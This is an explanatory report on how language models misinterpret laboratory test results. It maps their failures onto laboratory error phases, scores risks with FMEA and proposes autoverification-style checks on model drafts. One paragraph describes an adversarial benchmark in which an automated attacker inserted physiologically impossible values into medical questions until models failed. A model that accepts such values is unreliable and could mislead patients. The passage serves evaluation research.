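The most direct test of this ability is an old one, *GPT-4 Underperforms Experts in Detecting IV Fluid Contamination* (2023). It dealt with blood that has mixed with fluid from a drip, usually because someone drew it too close to the line. The researchers simulated this by adjusting the results of common blood panels as if a tenth or a quarter of the sample were salt solution, with or without 5% dextrose, a form of glucose. GPT-4 and eight health workers then had to decide which panels were real.

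Contamination with dextrose should be easier to notice. The fluid contains 5,000 mg/dL of glucose, so a sample that is one-tenth drip fluid gains about 500 mg/dL, enough to look like a diabetic emergency. Yet GPT-4's accuracy on this set was only 57%, which is poor when there are two possible answers. On the set without dextrose, its accuracy was between 57% and 71%. The health workers scored between 73% and 80% on both sets. Answers given with high confidence were no more likely to be right.

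Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad searched the literature up to August 2026 and discuss no newer test of a language model on this problem. They report that the same group later built a specialised machine-learning model that found contaminated samples which routine laboratory checks had missed.

Other early evidence suggests that chatbots could draw on information about sample errors but didn't always do so. *Comparison of three chatbots as an assistant for problem-solving in clinical laboratory* (Abusoglu, Serdar and colleagues, 2023) tested four chatbots in June 2023 on 20 invented cases involving laboratory problems, such as haemolysed, misidentified and wrongly stored samples. For accuracy, experts gave 88.9% of the available marks to GPT-4 and 54.4% to GPT-3.5. The chatbots correctly solved a case of biotin interference. But none commented on the low lipase that the researchers had included in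 a case of acute pancreatitis, which normally raises this enzyme. A result can be falsely low when there is so much enzyme that it uses up the test's chemicals before the analyser takes its reading.

A small test from May 2025, WellnessPulse's *How Good Are AI Models at Analyzing Blood Test Results?*, came closer to what patients do. Laboratory specialists made up an electrolyte panel with a testing error, and the health website asked five chatbots to flag abnormal values and explain them in simple language. None noticed the error, though all gave at least a partial recommendation to see a specialist. This is weak evidence because the test used one case, one attempt per chatbot and one grader, and the website doesn't specify what the error was. Some of the models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also small or already dated.

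Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested stronger models, including OpenAI's o3, with physiologically impossible values. An automated attacker rewrote medical questions that a model had answered well, in some cases by adding such a value. The model failed if its new answer was wrong or no longer met a criterion that its original answer had met. Impossible values were an effective attack on both multiple-choice questions and open-ended cases, which suggests that the models often treated them as real.

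The 76% average that Pan and colleagues give for open-ended cases is hard to turn into a failure rate for laboratory reports. It pools impossible values with two other kinds of attack, irrelevant stories and misleading hints. The attacker also saw each model's answers and tried again when an attack failed, whereas laboratory errors are accidental. The experiment shows that even capable models could accept an impossible value, but it doesn't measure how often they would accept a potassium result from a contaminated sample. No published figure seems to exist for the models that patients use today.

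### What the laboratory would have to pass on

Even a better model can't use information that isn't in its input. In 2025, a committee of the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) published recommendations on the information that should accompany laboratory data in machine-learning studies. *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*, by Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues, divides this information into two groups. Metadata help a reader judge whether a result is valid, and include the method, the unit and the analyser. Peridata help a reader interpret the result for a particular patient, and include the quality of the sample and how long it was kept before analysis.

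Their minimum list includes standard test and unit codes as well as most of the items below.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Specimen type and tube | Glucose can differ between tubes with different additives |
| Collection time | Glucose can change if the sample waits too long before processing |
| Method and analyser | A rapid bedside troponin may not be comparable with a high-sensitivity laboratory one |
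| Haemolysis index | Burst cells raise potassium and AST, an enzyme that doctors use to check the liver |
| Fasting status | A normal glucose after a meal can look high by fasting standards |

Niu and colleagues describe an EFLM evaluation in which an early version of ChatGPT warned of diabetes without considering whether the patient had fasted, even though a high glucose with a normal HbA1c suggested the patient might not have.

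Carobene and colleagues wrote the checklist for researchers who develop models from laboratory data, but a chatbot that explains a single report needs the same facts. Laboratory computers often store these facts already but rarely export them. The checklist doesn't name supplements or earlier results, so a model that received every item on it could still miss an error caused by biotin or by a sample from the wrong patient.

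Some laboratory systems give the model more information. Mindray, a Chinese maker of analysers, has developed a language model with a hospital. The company says that for difficult samples, the model checks the serum quality and the state of the instrument, then considers the patient's test history and medical records. These cover most of the clues that cells have burst or samples have been mixed up, but the company's account is marketing and gives no measurement of how many bad samples the model catches.

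A model given a clue that a result is wrong may still misinterpret it. GPT-5, for example, invented facts about the analyser alerts that Ye and colleagues gave it. A haemolysis index is also hard to interpret without knowing how much a given level of haemolysis affects that test on that machine.

The EFLM has set up another committee to collect that information. *Establishing the laboratory error database* (Çubukçu, Sonntag and colleagues, March 2026) sets out plans for an open, continuously updated database of laboratory errors. The database will cover how far each error shifts a result, how severe the harm could be, and how both vary between analysers and generations of a test. Its data will come from published research, manufacturers, and other sources such as incident reports and external quality assessment, in which many laboratories test the same samples and compare their results.

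One example is the effect of haemolysis on troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. Haemolysis barely affected some modern high-sensitivity tests but severely distorted results from some older ones, and the effect was greater when the patient's troponin was low. A general warning that "haemolysis may affect this result" would therefore be too alarming for one hospital and too mild for another. A model that could look up the test, the analyser and the haemolysis index could give a more precise warning.

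The committee uses language models to build the database. Claude screens the literature, then Claude and Google's NotebookLM extract the data from full papers. If either model miscopies the size of an error from a paper, any chatbot that relies on the database could repeat the wrong figure to patients, so people need to check the entries against the original papers first.

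## Where do these mistakes fit in laboratory medicine's error classification?

Laboratories classify errors by the step of testing at which they happened, because the step usually shows who could have prevented them. Classifying language models' mistakes the same way shows which ones resemble errors that laboratories already know how to control.

### The total testing process

The total testing process runs from the decision to order a test to the action taken on its result. The idea goes back to the pathologist George Lundberg, who described testing as a "brain-to-brain loop" in 1981. *The Brain-to-Brain Loop Concept for Laboratory Testing 40 Years After Its Introduction* (Plebani, Laposata and Lundberg, 2011) describes a loop that starts in the brain of the physician who selects the tests and ends when the result reaches that physician. According to Plebani's *Total testing process* (2019),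 definitions from the 1990s extended the loop to the moment when a health professional acts on the result.

Laboratory testing has three main phases. The preanalytical phase is everything before measurement, such as ordering the test, drawing the blood and taking it to the laboratory. The analytical phase is the measurement itself, and the postanalytical phase covers checking, reporting and using the result. In the invented report, whoever drew the man's blood probably burst the red cells, which was a preanalytical error. The analyser then correctly measured the potassium in the tube, and the laboratory added its warning in the postanalytical phase.

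Laboratory staff have little control over the first and last steps of testing. Plebani and Lippi (2011), in *Closing the brain-to-brain loop in laboratory testing*, use "pre-pre-analytical" for the early steps outside the laboratory, such as choosing a test. "Post-post-analytical" steps are the final ones, in which someone reads, interprets and acts on the result. They consider both groups of steps more prone to error than those in between. Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues (2020), in *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 21% of the tests doctors ordered were inappropriate. Doctors also failed to order about 45% of indicated tests, though few studies had measured this.

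The phase of a model's mistake therefore depends on who uses the model. A wrong comment that a laboratory's model adds to a report is a postanalytical error under the laboratory's control. If a patient gets the same comment from a chatbot at home, the error is post-postanalytical, and the laboratory will probably never hear of it.

A language model's misinterpretation of a test result would count as a laboratory error in the broad sense. The definition in a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which Plebani quotes, covers failures at any point "from ordering examinations to reporting results and appropriately interpreting and reacting to them". It therefore includes errors that are not the laboratory's fault.

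### What laboratories count

In *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors* (2025), Lin reports error counts from the core laboratory of Washington University in St. Louis. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the laboratory reported 37.7 million billable results from about 11 million specimens and recorded 87,317 errors. Haemolysis accounted for 60,748 of them, or 69.6%.

Excluding haemolysis leaves 26,569 errors. Lin gives the rate as 600 per million billable results, but the published totals give about 705. By either rate, the laboratory recorded fewer than one such error per thousand results.

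In *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory*, Van Moll, Egberts and colleagues (2023) sorted 327 voluntary incident reports from a hospital in Utrecht, the Netherlands, into 36 steps of the testing process. They also judged how badly each incident had affected the patient.

| Phase | Share of errors, Washington University, without haemolysis | Share of incident reports, Utrecht | Utrecht reports with major or disastrous consequences |
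|---|---|---|---|
| Preanalytical | 94.6% | 77.1% | 10 of 252 (4%) |
| Analytical | 1.7% | 13.5% | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| Postanalytical | 3.7% | 8.0% | 7 of 26 (27%) |

There were few serious incidents, but the pattern makes sense. Van Moll and colleagues explain that a preanalytical error often stops or delays the test, whereas people take longer to detect a later error and may treat the patient based on it. In one case, a baby's lipase came back as 858, up from 51 the day before. Doctors suspected pancreatitis and started extra fluids. The next day, a scan showed no sign of pancreatitis and a new result was 41. The laboratory reanalysed the original sample and got 28.

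### What the counts miss

The St. Louis laboratory identified errors from problems its technologists recorded when they stepped in, incident reports filed by hospital staff and physicians, and automated computer reports. These methods work well for a haemolysed or unlabelled tube, but they capture a doctor's misreading of a correct result only if someone notices and reports it. The 3.7% is therefore the postanalytical share of detected errors, and the true share is probably higher.

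Rates from different laboratories are hard to compare for the same reason. *Risk analysis and assessment based on Sigma metrics and intended use* gives rates from 0.012% to 0.6% of all test results, a fiftyfold difference. Mrazek and colleagues cite two older studies, published in 1997 and 2007, that attributed 19% to 23% of errors to the postanalytical phase, several times the share in St. Louis.

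Only one of the 327 reports in Utrecht concerned a clinician who had misinterpreted a result. Mrazek and colleagues report that incorrect interpretation accounted for up to 37% of missed or delayed diagnoses in closed malpractice claims. Clinicians seldom report their own misreadings, and many never find out about them, while malpractice claims overrepresent errors that seriously harmed someone. Neither number shows how often clinicians misread results, so there is no good human error rate to compare with a model's.

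*Bringing the clinical laboratory into the strategy to advance diagnostic excellence* cites a larger set of 3,466 claims, 52% of which involved diagnostic errors linked to a step in the testing process. Survey evidence also suggests that doctors often don't ask the laboratory for help. In one survey, nearly 8% of primary care physicians reported uncertainty about interpreting results, but only 6% consulted laboratory professionals when unsure.

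### Eight model failures and their nearest laboratory errors

Nobody seems to have published a mapping of language model failures onto known laboratory errors. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad come closest, but they sort AI tools by the laboratory problem each one addresses rather than sorting the mistakes the tools make. The following table is therefore an original synthesis, not an established standard. It assumes that the model explains a finished report.

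| Model failure | Phase | Nearest laboratory error | Existing safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented interval | Postanalytical | Report prints an unsuitable interval | Laboratory periodically verifies its intervals | Nobody verifies an interval that a model supplies |
| Wrong conversion | Postanalytical | Report gives the wrong unit | Laboratory's computer assigns each test a fixed unit | Model converts after the report has left that computer |
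| Arithmetic slip | Postanalytical | Software calculates a result with a faulty formula | Staff test the formula before use | Model may do each calculation afresh |
| Transcription error | Postanalytical | Someone types a result wrongly | Analyser sends results directly to the computer | Patients retype results, and a model can copy the wrong column |
| Missed critical value | Postanalytical | Laboratory reports a critical result late or not at all | List of critical values and a documented call | Call goes to a clinician, while the patient may read that all is well |
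| Unnoticed sample fault | Fault is preanalytical, oversight is postanalytical | Laboratory releases a result from a bad sample | Haemolysis index, delta check, comments | Clues may not reach the model |
| Unsupported diagnosis | Post-postanalytical | Clinician misinterprets a result | Interpretive comments, advice from the laboratory | Laboratory seldom learns of the misinterpretation |
| Different answers to the same report | No clear phase | Analyser gives scattered results for one sample | Repeated measurement of control samples | No agreed limit on how far explanations may vary |

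Laboratories control errors in reference intervals, units, formulas and transcription mainly by using tested software for these tasks. A language model reintroduces the risk of these errors when it repeats the tasks after the report has left that software.

Software can't protect against an unsupported diagnosis in the same way, because it has no single correct value to look up. Laboratories guard against this error with advice, which helps only if the reader asks for it, and comments, which help only if the reader understands them.

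A sample fault that the model misses is hard to classify. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad classify a tool by the source of the error it addresses, so they count software that detects contaminated samples as preanalytical, even though it works on finished results. By that rule, a model's failure to detect haemolysis would also be preanalytical. But the cells burst before the model received the report, and better blood drawing would not improve the model. The table therefore lists the sample fault and the model's failure to detect it separately.

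Corrections are another weak point, and they affect every row. Mrazek and colleagues cite a study in which a laboratory corrected only 0.01% of its reported results, but documented telling the responsible person in only 58% of those cases. If a patient has already pasted the original report into a chatbot, the laboratory cannot withdraw the chatbot's explanation of the wrong result.

### Where the mapping fails

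Most of the failures in the table occur in the postanalytical phase or later, where laboratories measure least. An international set of quality indicators covers the whole testing process, but one of its indicators for interpretation is the number of reports with interpretive comments. A laboratory that let a model comment on every report would score very well on this indicator, even if many of the comments were wrong.

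Human misreadings also differ from laboratory errors in how they spread. A calibration error can shift every potassium result from an analyser in the same direction, and laboratories catch it by regularly measuring a control sample with a known value. A doctor's misreading affects only that doctor's patients, and a colleague may read the next result correctly.

Because many users share the same model, a fault in it can affect thousands of reports, as a calibration error can, but it may appear only with certain wordings. For example, a model might convert triglycerides correctly when a patient asks for mg/dL but wrongly when the patient asks for "American units". The nearest equivalent of a control sample is a stored test report with a known answer, which would catch this fault only if the test question asked for "American units".

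If a fault in a language model appears with one in ten wordings of a question, a single wording chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing it. With 20 wordings, the chance falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and it takes 29 to bring it below 5%. An analyser needs far fewer checks because a shift in its calibration affects the control sample and the patients' samples alike.

Fluent text makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. Many laboratory errors leave a trace that staff can see, such as a clot in the tube or a name that doesn't match the request form. A model's wrong explanation usually reads just like a right one, and its stated confidence does little to distinguish them. The least harmful errors at Utrecht were often those that stopped testing. A model's mistake rarely stops anything, so in this respect it resembles the rarer and more harmful errors that occur later in the process.

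### Sorting failures by cause

An error's phase shows where it happened but not its cause, which determines the remedy. Ye and colleagues separated hallucinations from reasoning errors in blood count reports and recommended a different safeguard for each. To prevent hallucinations about analyser alerts, they would give the model laboratory guidelines and the instrument's manual. For reasoning errors, they would have senior haematologists review the recommendations, because a manual can't show whether a conclusion fits the patient.

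Their two categories have no obvious place for an omission, such as an answer that never mentions the haemolysis comment. Omissions are common in studies that look for them. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a classification from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. A language model identified the first major error in each answer, then grouped the errors into 17 categories.

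| Selected category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted task | 11.5% |
| Faulty logic | 9.1% |
| Wrong computation | 8.5% |
| Factual error | 5.7% |
| Unit conversion | 1.8% |
| Failure to detect an existing error | 0.7% |

The datasets covered programming, mathematics and tables as well as medical questions, so the shares would be different for laboratory reports. For example, unit conversion made up a larger share of Llama 3.1 8B's errors in medical calculations. Failure to detect an existing error is probably rare in this list because few of the tasks contained one. In laboratory reports, it could be one of the most dangerous categories because it includes failing to notice a sample fault.

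Most of the models were also older. The categories are more likely than the percentages to stay useful, although a newer model could fail in a way that no category describes.

In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) instead borrowed categories from research on doctors' errors. They sorted GPT-4's errors into comprehension and reasoning, and then into nine subtypes, including anchoring bias (too much weight on one piece of information), premature closure (a conclusion without enough evidence) and stark omission (ignoring information that was needed). GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its answers about cancer patients' notes, and 85.4% of the errors were in reasoning. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates may not hold for current models.

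The bias categories would suit some laboratory mistakes well. A model that attributes a potassium of 5.9 to kidney disease and ignores a normal creatinine is anchoring on one result. But "bias" describes the pattern of the answer and doesn't show that the model erred for the same reason a doctor would. The categories also don't distinguish a wrong unit from a wrong reference interval, since both would probably count as factual errors. A laboratory would need to know which one occurred to fix it.

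Research on radiology reports also supports giving omissions their own category. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* divided inaccurate answers into misinterpretations, omissions and hallucinations. When asked how certain a diagnosis was, GPT-4o mini left out something important in 30.2% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for Grok. Both models explained medical terms almost perfectly, so a test limited to vocabulary would have shown little difference between them.

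These classifications also depend on who does the sorting. Kenaston's human reviewers agreed closely (kappa of at least 0.85), but GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same task, could detect fairly well whether an answer contained an error but could not reliably identify the subtype. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked their categories by having another model choose between the assigned label and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned label 92% of the time. This test is easy because a random alternative is often obviously wrong, so the percentages in their list are best read as approximate.

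None of these categories shows how much harm an error could do. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an invented citation counts as much as an invented treatment protocol in a simple hallucination rate, so they also graded the errors of five models by severity.

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations in discharge summaries at a Japanese hospital. Five of the six outright fabrications could have affected diagnosis or management, compared with five of the other thirteen hallucinations. The only omission was also serious. These numbers are small, but they illustrate why a laboratory would want to record both the type and the severity of each error.

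### Ranking the risks

Laboratories already have a method for weighing errors by risk. ISO 22367, the international standard on risk management in medical laboratories, treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A common way to apply this is failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists everything that could go wrong, scores each failure for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. The team then addresses the failures with the highest products first.

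Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Qualitative–Quantitative FMEA Model for Risk Management in Clinical Laboratory Automation*, used the method on three automated laboratory lines at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Each score runs from 1 to 5:

| Score | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More work or cost | Less than once a year | Automatic alert, or easy to spot after simple training |
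| 3 | Wrong result or repeat sample | 4 to 11 times a year | Needs professional skill, special equipment or manual data analysis |
| 5 | Threat to life | At least 52 times a year | Hard to detect with current methods |

A severity of 4 includes misdiagnosis and inappropriate treatment. A product of 50 or more is a high risk that needs immediate action, 25 to 49 is medium, and below 25 is low.

The same scales can score two of the model failures. Suppose a model on a hospital portal explains 100,000 reports a year directly to patients, and no one reviews its answers. If 2,000 reports lack a reference interval and the model supplies an unsuitable one for 5% of them, it makes 100 such errors a year, which scores 5 for occurrence. If 200 reports contain a critical value and the model fails to convey the urgency in 2% of them, it makes four such errors a year, which scores 3. Patients are unlikely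 to notice either mistake, so both score 5 for detection.

The table compares these invented scores with the ones that Wei and colleagues gave to the nearest errors on their Abbott line.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uses an unsuitable interval | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 (medium) |
| Model invents an interval | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 (high) |
| Laboratory reports a critical result late | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 (low) |
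| Model misses a critical value | 5 | 3 | 5 | 75 (high) |

Detection makes the biggest difference for critical values. Reporting one late could kill a patient, but that error scores only 10 because the laboratory's computer shows staff a pop-up reminder, which the model's mistake doesn't trigger.

A score of 5 for detection may be too harsh, however, because the laboratory will still telephone the clinician. If the call reliably gets the patient to hospital in time, a detection score of 1 would be fairer, and the product would fall to 15. But a patient who has just read that the result is harmless may ignore a missed call from the clinic. The team would have to find out how often that happens before lowering the score.

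Multiplying the scores can also put risks in the wrong order. The invented interval gets a higher product than the missed critical value, although the missed value is more likely to kill someone within hours. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2, and the products look more precise than they are. On two of the lines in Shenzhen, a lost sample scored 5 for severity but was rated low risk because it almost never happened. For a model that advises patients, it would be safer to review every failure with a severity of 5, whatever its product.

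Different teams may also score the same failure differently. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method is subjective and used the laboratory's own records to score occurrence where they could. Scales also vary. *EFLM Working Group Accreditation and ISO/CEN standards on dealing with ISO 15189*, which covers how long laboratories should keep records, rates probability with letters, from A for virtually impossible to E for almost inevitable. The products of two hospitals' scores are therefore hard to compare.

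The occurrence scale is also a problem for large companies because it counts events per year. With as many users as ChatGPT has, even a very rare failure would probably happen at least 52 times a year and score 5, so the score would no longer separate common failures from rare ones. A company of that size would do better to use a rate, such as the number of missed critical values per thousand reports that contain a critical value.

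The method is most useful for comparing the same system before and after a change. Wei and colleagues introduced measures such as faster sample transport and closer quality control, then rescored the lines using data from 2024. The most serious risks had fallen to medium or low. A hospital could likewise rescore the lines for its model after giving it the laboratory's reference intervals, and after each model update.

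## Could autoverification rules check a language model?

Fixed rules can catch a wrong number or a missing test in a language model's explanation, but they can't tell whether a conclusion drawn from the right numbers makes sense. The idea is still attractive because laboratories already trust autoverification with their own results. In autoverification, validated computer rules release most results without human review and hold the exceptions for a person to check.

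The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes the two main guidelines on autoverification. *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (AUTO10, 2006) covers how to design, validate and customise the rules. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (AUTO15, 2019) adds recommendations for fields such as chemistry, coagulation and urinalysis. CLSI reaffirmed AUTO15 in 2025, but both guidelines predate ChatGPT, so a laboratory that wants to use autoverification to check a model's text has to adapt the method on its own.

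### One potassium result, rule by rule

Suppose the 58-year-old man in the invented report has his repeat test, and it shows a potassium of 7.1 mmol/L. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) lists the rules that a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, uses for potassium. The table applies those rules to his result, using the invented laboratory's reference interval and critical value.

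| Check | Condition for release | The man's sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control status | Control samples with known values read correctly | They did | Pass |
| Instrument flags | No warning of a clot or a mechanical fault | No warning | Pass |
| Interference indices | Little haemolysis, bilirubin or fat in the serum | All low | Pass |
| Limit check | Between 3.5 and 5.1 mmol/L | 7.1 | Hold |
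| Delta check | Within 14.4% of a result from the past 90 days | Up 20% from 5.9 | Hold |
| Consistency between tests | No combination that suggests a faulty sample | Calcium, magnesium, alkaline phosphatase and glucose all normal | Pass |
| Critical value | Below 6.2 mmol/L | 7.1 | Hold and telephone |

The software runs all the checks at once. If any check fails, it holds the result and shows the specialist which ones failed. Here, the specialist would telephone a clinician and then release the result by hand.

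The consistency check includes two alerts for faulty samples. The first is meant to detect contamination with EDTA, a tube additive that raises potassium and lowers calcium. It goes off when potassium is above 7 mmol/L and at least one of three other results is low (calcium below 8 mg/dL, magnesium below 1.2 mg/dL or alkaline phosphatase below 50 U/L). The second is for blood left too long before processing, when the cells use up glucose and leak potassium without bursting. It requires potassium above 6 mmol/L, glucose below 40 mg/dL and a low haemolysis index.

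These alerts are only hints. Many healthy adults have an alkaline phosphatase of 45, so a patient with a true potassium of 7.1 could set off the EDTA alert. The rules ensure that someone looks at the man's result before it goes out, but they don't establish his true potassium.

### Delta checks

Çinpolat set each delta limit at the test's reference change value, so the limits vary widely. The limit is 5.0% for sodium but 95.1% for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that fluctuates a lot in healthy people.

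A delta check can hold a result that looks normal. If a patient's potassium rises from 4.0 to 4.6 mmol/L, the software holds the second result because the change is 15%, even though both values are inside the reference interval. The patient may have started a new medicine, or the second tube may contain someone else's blood.

Delta checks can also help abnormal results pass autoverification. *Development and assessment of autoverification system for routine coagulation assays* (Limpornpugdee, Tanticharoenkarn and colleagues) describes a system that King Chulalongkorn Memorial Hospital in Bangkok uses for two clotting tests. If a patient has a result from the past 90 days, the software applies a delta check. It uses the limit check only for patients without a recent result. The software can therefore release stable results for a patient on a blood thinner, whose clotting time is meant to be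 long, instead of holding them at every visit. Results beyond the critical limits still go to a person.

Machine learning can extend the comparison to several analytes at once. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe neural networks that detected simulated mix-ups in tumour marker results more consistently than fixed percentage limits did. The networks also did better in three outside laboratories, though the size of the advantage varied with the marker and the laboratory.

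### How laboratories test their rules

A rule can fail because the software doesn't do what the laboratory intended, or because the laboratory left something out. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how KingMed, a Chinese laboratory network, tests for the two problems separately.

In the first stage, the software applies a new rule to real reports and prompts the reviewer to mark whether its output was correct. KingMed tested 833 rules for 30 assays this way. Staff confirmed 782 (94%) and deleted the other 51. Most of the failures were human errors, such as a wrong capital letter in a rule's search text, which kept the rule from ever producing a warning. This fault is easy to overlook because a working rule also produces no warnings when there is nothing to catch.

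In the second stage, staff continue to release every report themselves while the software counts the reports that passed the rules and needed no correction. When the count reaches a target, such as 3,000, automatic release begins. If a reviewer corrects a report that had passed and attributes the mistake to the rules, the count goes back to zero and automatic release stops. Of the 30 assays, 24 passed this stage easily, and six needed new or changed rules. For example, the limits for urea were too wide, and the rules for cortisol did not account for its normal rise and fall over 24 hours.

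KingMed has released over 3.5 million reports automatically since 2019 without a clinical complaint. That record is encouraging, but clinicians have no reason to complain about a wrong result that looks plausible.

Staff in Çanakkale tested each rule with simulated results at, above and below its threshold. They also used difficult real samples, and where they had none, they added interfering substances to ordinary ones. They spent about six months on this and checked almost 15,000 patient reports.

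### How often the rules are wrong

Limpornpugdee and colleagues used 70,865 past results to develop their rules for two tests, prothrombin time (PT) and activated partial thromboplastin time (APTT), which measure how many seconds a patient's plasma takes to clot. In the first five months after its launch in March 2024, the system automatically released 63.3% of 159,183 results. Since 61.6% of the results were abnormal, at least 24.9% of all results must have been both abnormal and automatically released.

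In an evaluation that October, the rules held 93.0% of the results that needed a person's attention and released 65.0% of those that didn't. They wrongly released about 0.1% of all results, in every case because the analyser had missed a partial clot.

Most of the clots changed the result only slightly, though in one sample the APTT was 20.4 seconds instead of 26.8. Tighter limits and extra instrument flags didn't solve the problem. Almost half of the clotting tests came with a blood count, which uses a separate tube, so the laboratory began to hold a clotting result whenever the patient's blood count sample contained a clot. Among 12,971 results, this cut the wrong releases from 23 to 12.

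The rules also hold many results unnecessarily. In one month of the pilot phase, they held 3,681 results, but only 419 (11%) needed attention. Limpornpugdee and colleagues later put the share of justified holds at 59.7%, but with a detection rate of 93.0%, that would imply about 200 wrong releases instead of 12. The most common reason for a hold was an incorrectly filled tube, which affected 21.5% of all results.

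Other laboratories report better numbers. In *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić had seven Croatian specialists review 246,579 results from 167 biochemical tests. The specialists disagreed with only 45 releases and 2,057 holds, so they considered about 96% of the holds justified. Bangkok's figure of 11% is probably so much lower because the studies measured different things, since a specialist can agree that a surprising result needed review even if the review changed nothing.

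The two teams also use "false negative" in opposite senses. The Bangkok team uses it to mean a wrong release, while the Croatian team uses it to mean an unnecessary hold. Anyone who compares published error rates has to check which meaning a paper uses.

Two more systems show how much the figures vary. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* tested a system with fixed rules, while Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad review a biochemistry system that used machine learning.

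| System | Released automatically | Wrongly released |
|---|---|---|
| Clotting tests, Bangkok | 63.3% | About 0.1% |
| Biochemistry, Croatia | 80.7% | 0.02% |
| Thyroid tests | 75.2% | None in a trial sample of 151 |
| Biochemistry, machine learning | 88.1% | 0.62% |

The thyroid sample of 151 contained no errors, but that is still compatible with an error rate of 2%. The machine-learning system released the most and had the highest rate of wrong releases, but the definitions differ too much to rank the systems.

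### Checks before the model writes

A laboratory could use similar checks with a language model, running some on the report before it reaches the model and others on the draft the model produces. Published evidence on such rules for explanations of laboratory results is lacking, so the following design is a proposal.

Before the model receives a report, ordinary software would confirm four things:

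- Every result has a unit and a reference interval that fits the patient's age, sex and any pregnancy.
- The laboratory has released every result.
- The laboratory's comments and interference indices are attached.
- No result is a critical value.

If a unit is missing, the software can prompt for it. If the laboratory is still holding a result, the explanation has to wait. The software sends a critical value to a person and shows the patient a message clinicians wrote in advance, such as one with a number to call immediately. It would handle the man's potassium of 7.1 this way, and the model would never write about it.

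A model that explains only complete reports would often have to wait for a specialist. In Çanakkale, the software released 71% of individual results, but it released every result for only 21% of tubes. This is roughly what we would expect if each tube had four or five tests, since 0.71⁵ is 0.18. The model could instead explain the released results first and state clearly which ones are missing, but a patient may then be reassured by an incomplete report.

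A public chatbot can apply only some of these checks. It can ask for a unit or recognise that a potassium of 7.1 is dangerously high. But it may be unable to tell that the laboratory has held another result, and it has no staff to telephone the patient.

### Checks on the finished draft

Software can check numbers more easily than free text, so the model could fill in a form for each test, with separate fields for the name, value, unit and direction (low, normal or high), followed by a sentence of explanation. The software can compare the fields with the laboratory report and print the numbers itself, so the model cannot miscopy them in the final text.

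The table shows four checks applied to drafts about the man's original report, in which his potassium was 5.9, his haemoglobin was 126 and the sample was haemolysed.

| Check | Draft that it would hold | Draft that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every number matches the report | "Your potassium is 9.5" | "Your potassium is 5.9, so your heart is in danger" |
| Every "high", "low" or "normal" agrees with the flag | "Your haemoglobin is normal" | "Your haemoglobin is low, so you need a transfusion" |
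| No test or comment is missing | One that leaves out the haemolysis | One that mentions the haemolysis but misinterprets it |
| No forbidden advice | "Stop taking your blood pressure tablets" | "Give your tablets a rest for a few days" |

Each check needs exceptions. A converted value doesn't appear on the report, so the first check has to accept numbers from the software's unit converter. A search for "stop taking" would also hold "do not stop taking your tablets", which is good advice.

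The flag check can enforce a wrong answer. If a heart attack patient's LDL cholesterol is above the recommended level but isn't flagged, the check would pass a draft that calls it normal and hold one that correctly calls it too high. For such tests, the software should check the draft against the decision limit that applies to the patient, or send the draft to a person.

Two other parts of autoverification also apply to language models. The software stops releasing the model's drafts if the model fails on the stored test reports that serve as its control samples. As a counterpart to the delta check, the software also holds any draft that describes a result as rising or falling when the change is smaller than the reference change value.

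Staff would have to test these rules again after each model update, even if the rules hadn't changed. A new model may phrase dangerous advice in words that aren't on the old list, and the rule would miss it without warning, as KingMed's rule with the wrong capital letter did. CLSI's AUTO10 lists software updates and periodic revalidation as separate parts of validation.

### Wrong reasoning from correct numbers

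Suppose the model drafts this explanation for the man: "Your potassium of 5.9 is high, your haemoglobin of 126 is slightly low, and your sodium and creatinine are normal. The laboratory noted haemolysis. Together, these findings suggest that your red blood cells are breaking down inside your body, so you should ask your doctor about haemolytic anaemia."

This draft passes all four checks. The numbers and directions are right, nothing is missing, and asking a doctor is sensible advice. But the cells most likely burst in the tube, and the draft reports this sampling problem as a disease. A rule would catch the error only if someone had anticipated that particular combination of findings and written the rule to cover it. The same is true of a draft that interprets a treated patient's HbA1c as a new diagnosis of diabetes, or one that doesn't account for a medicine missing from the report.

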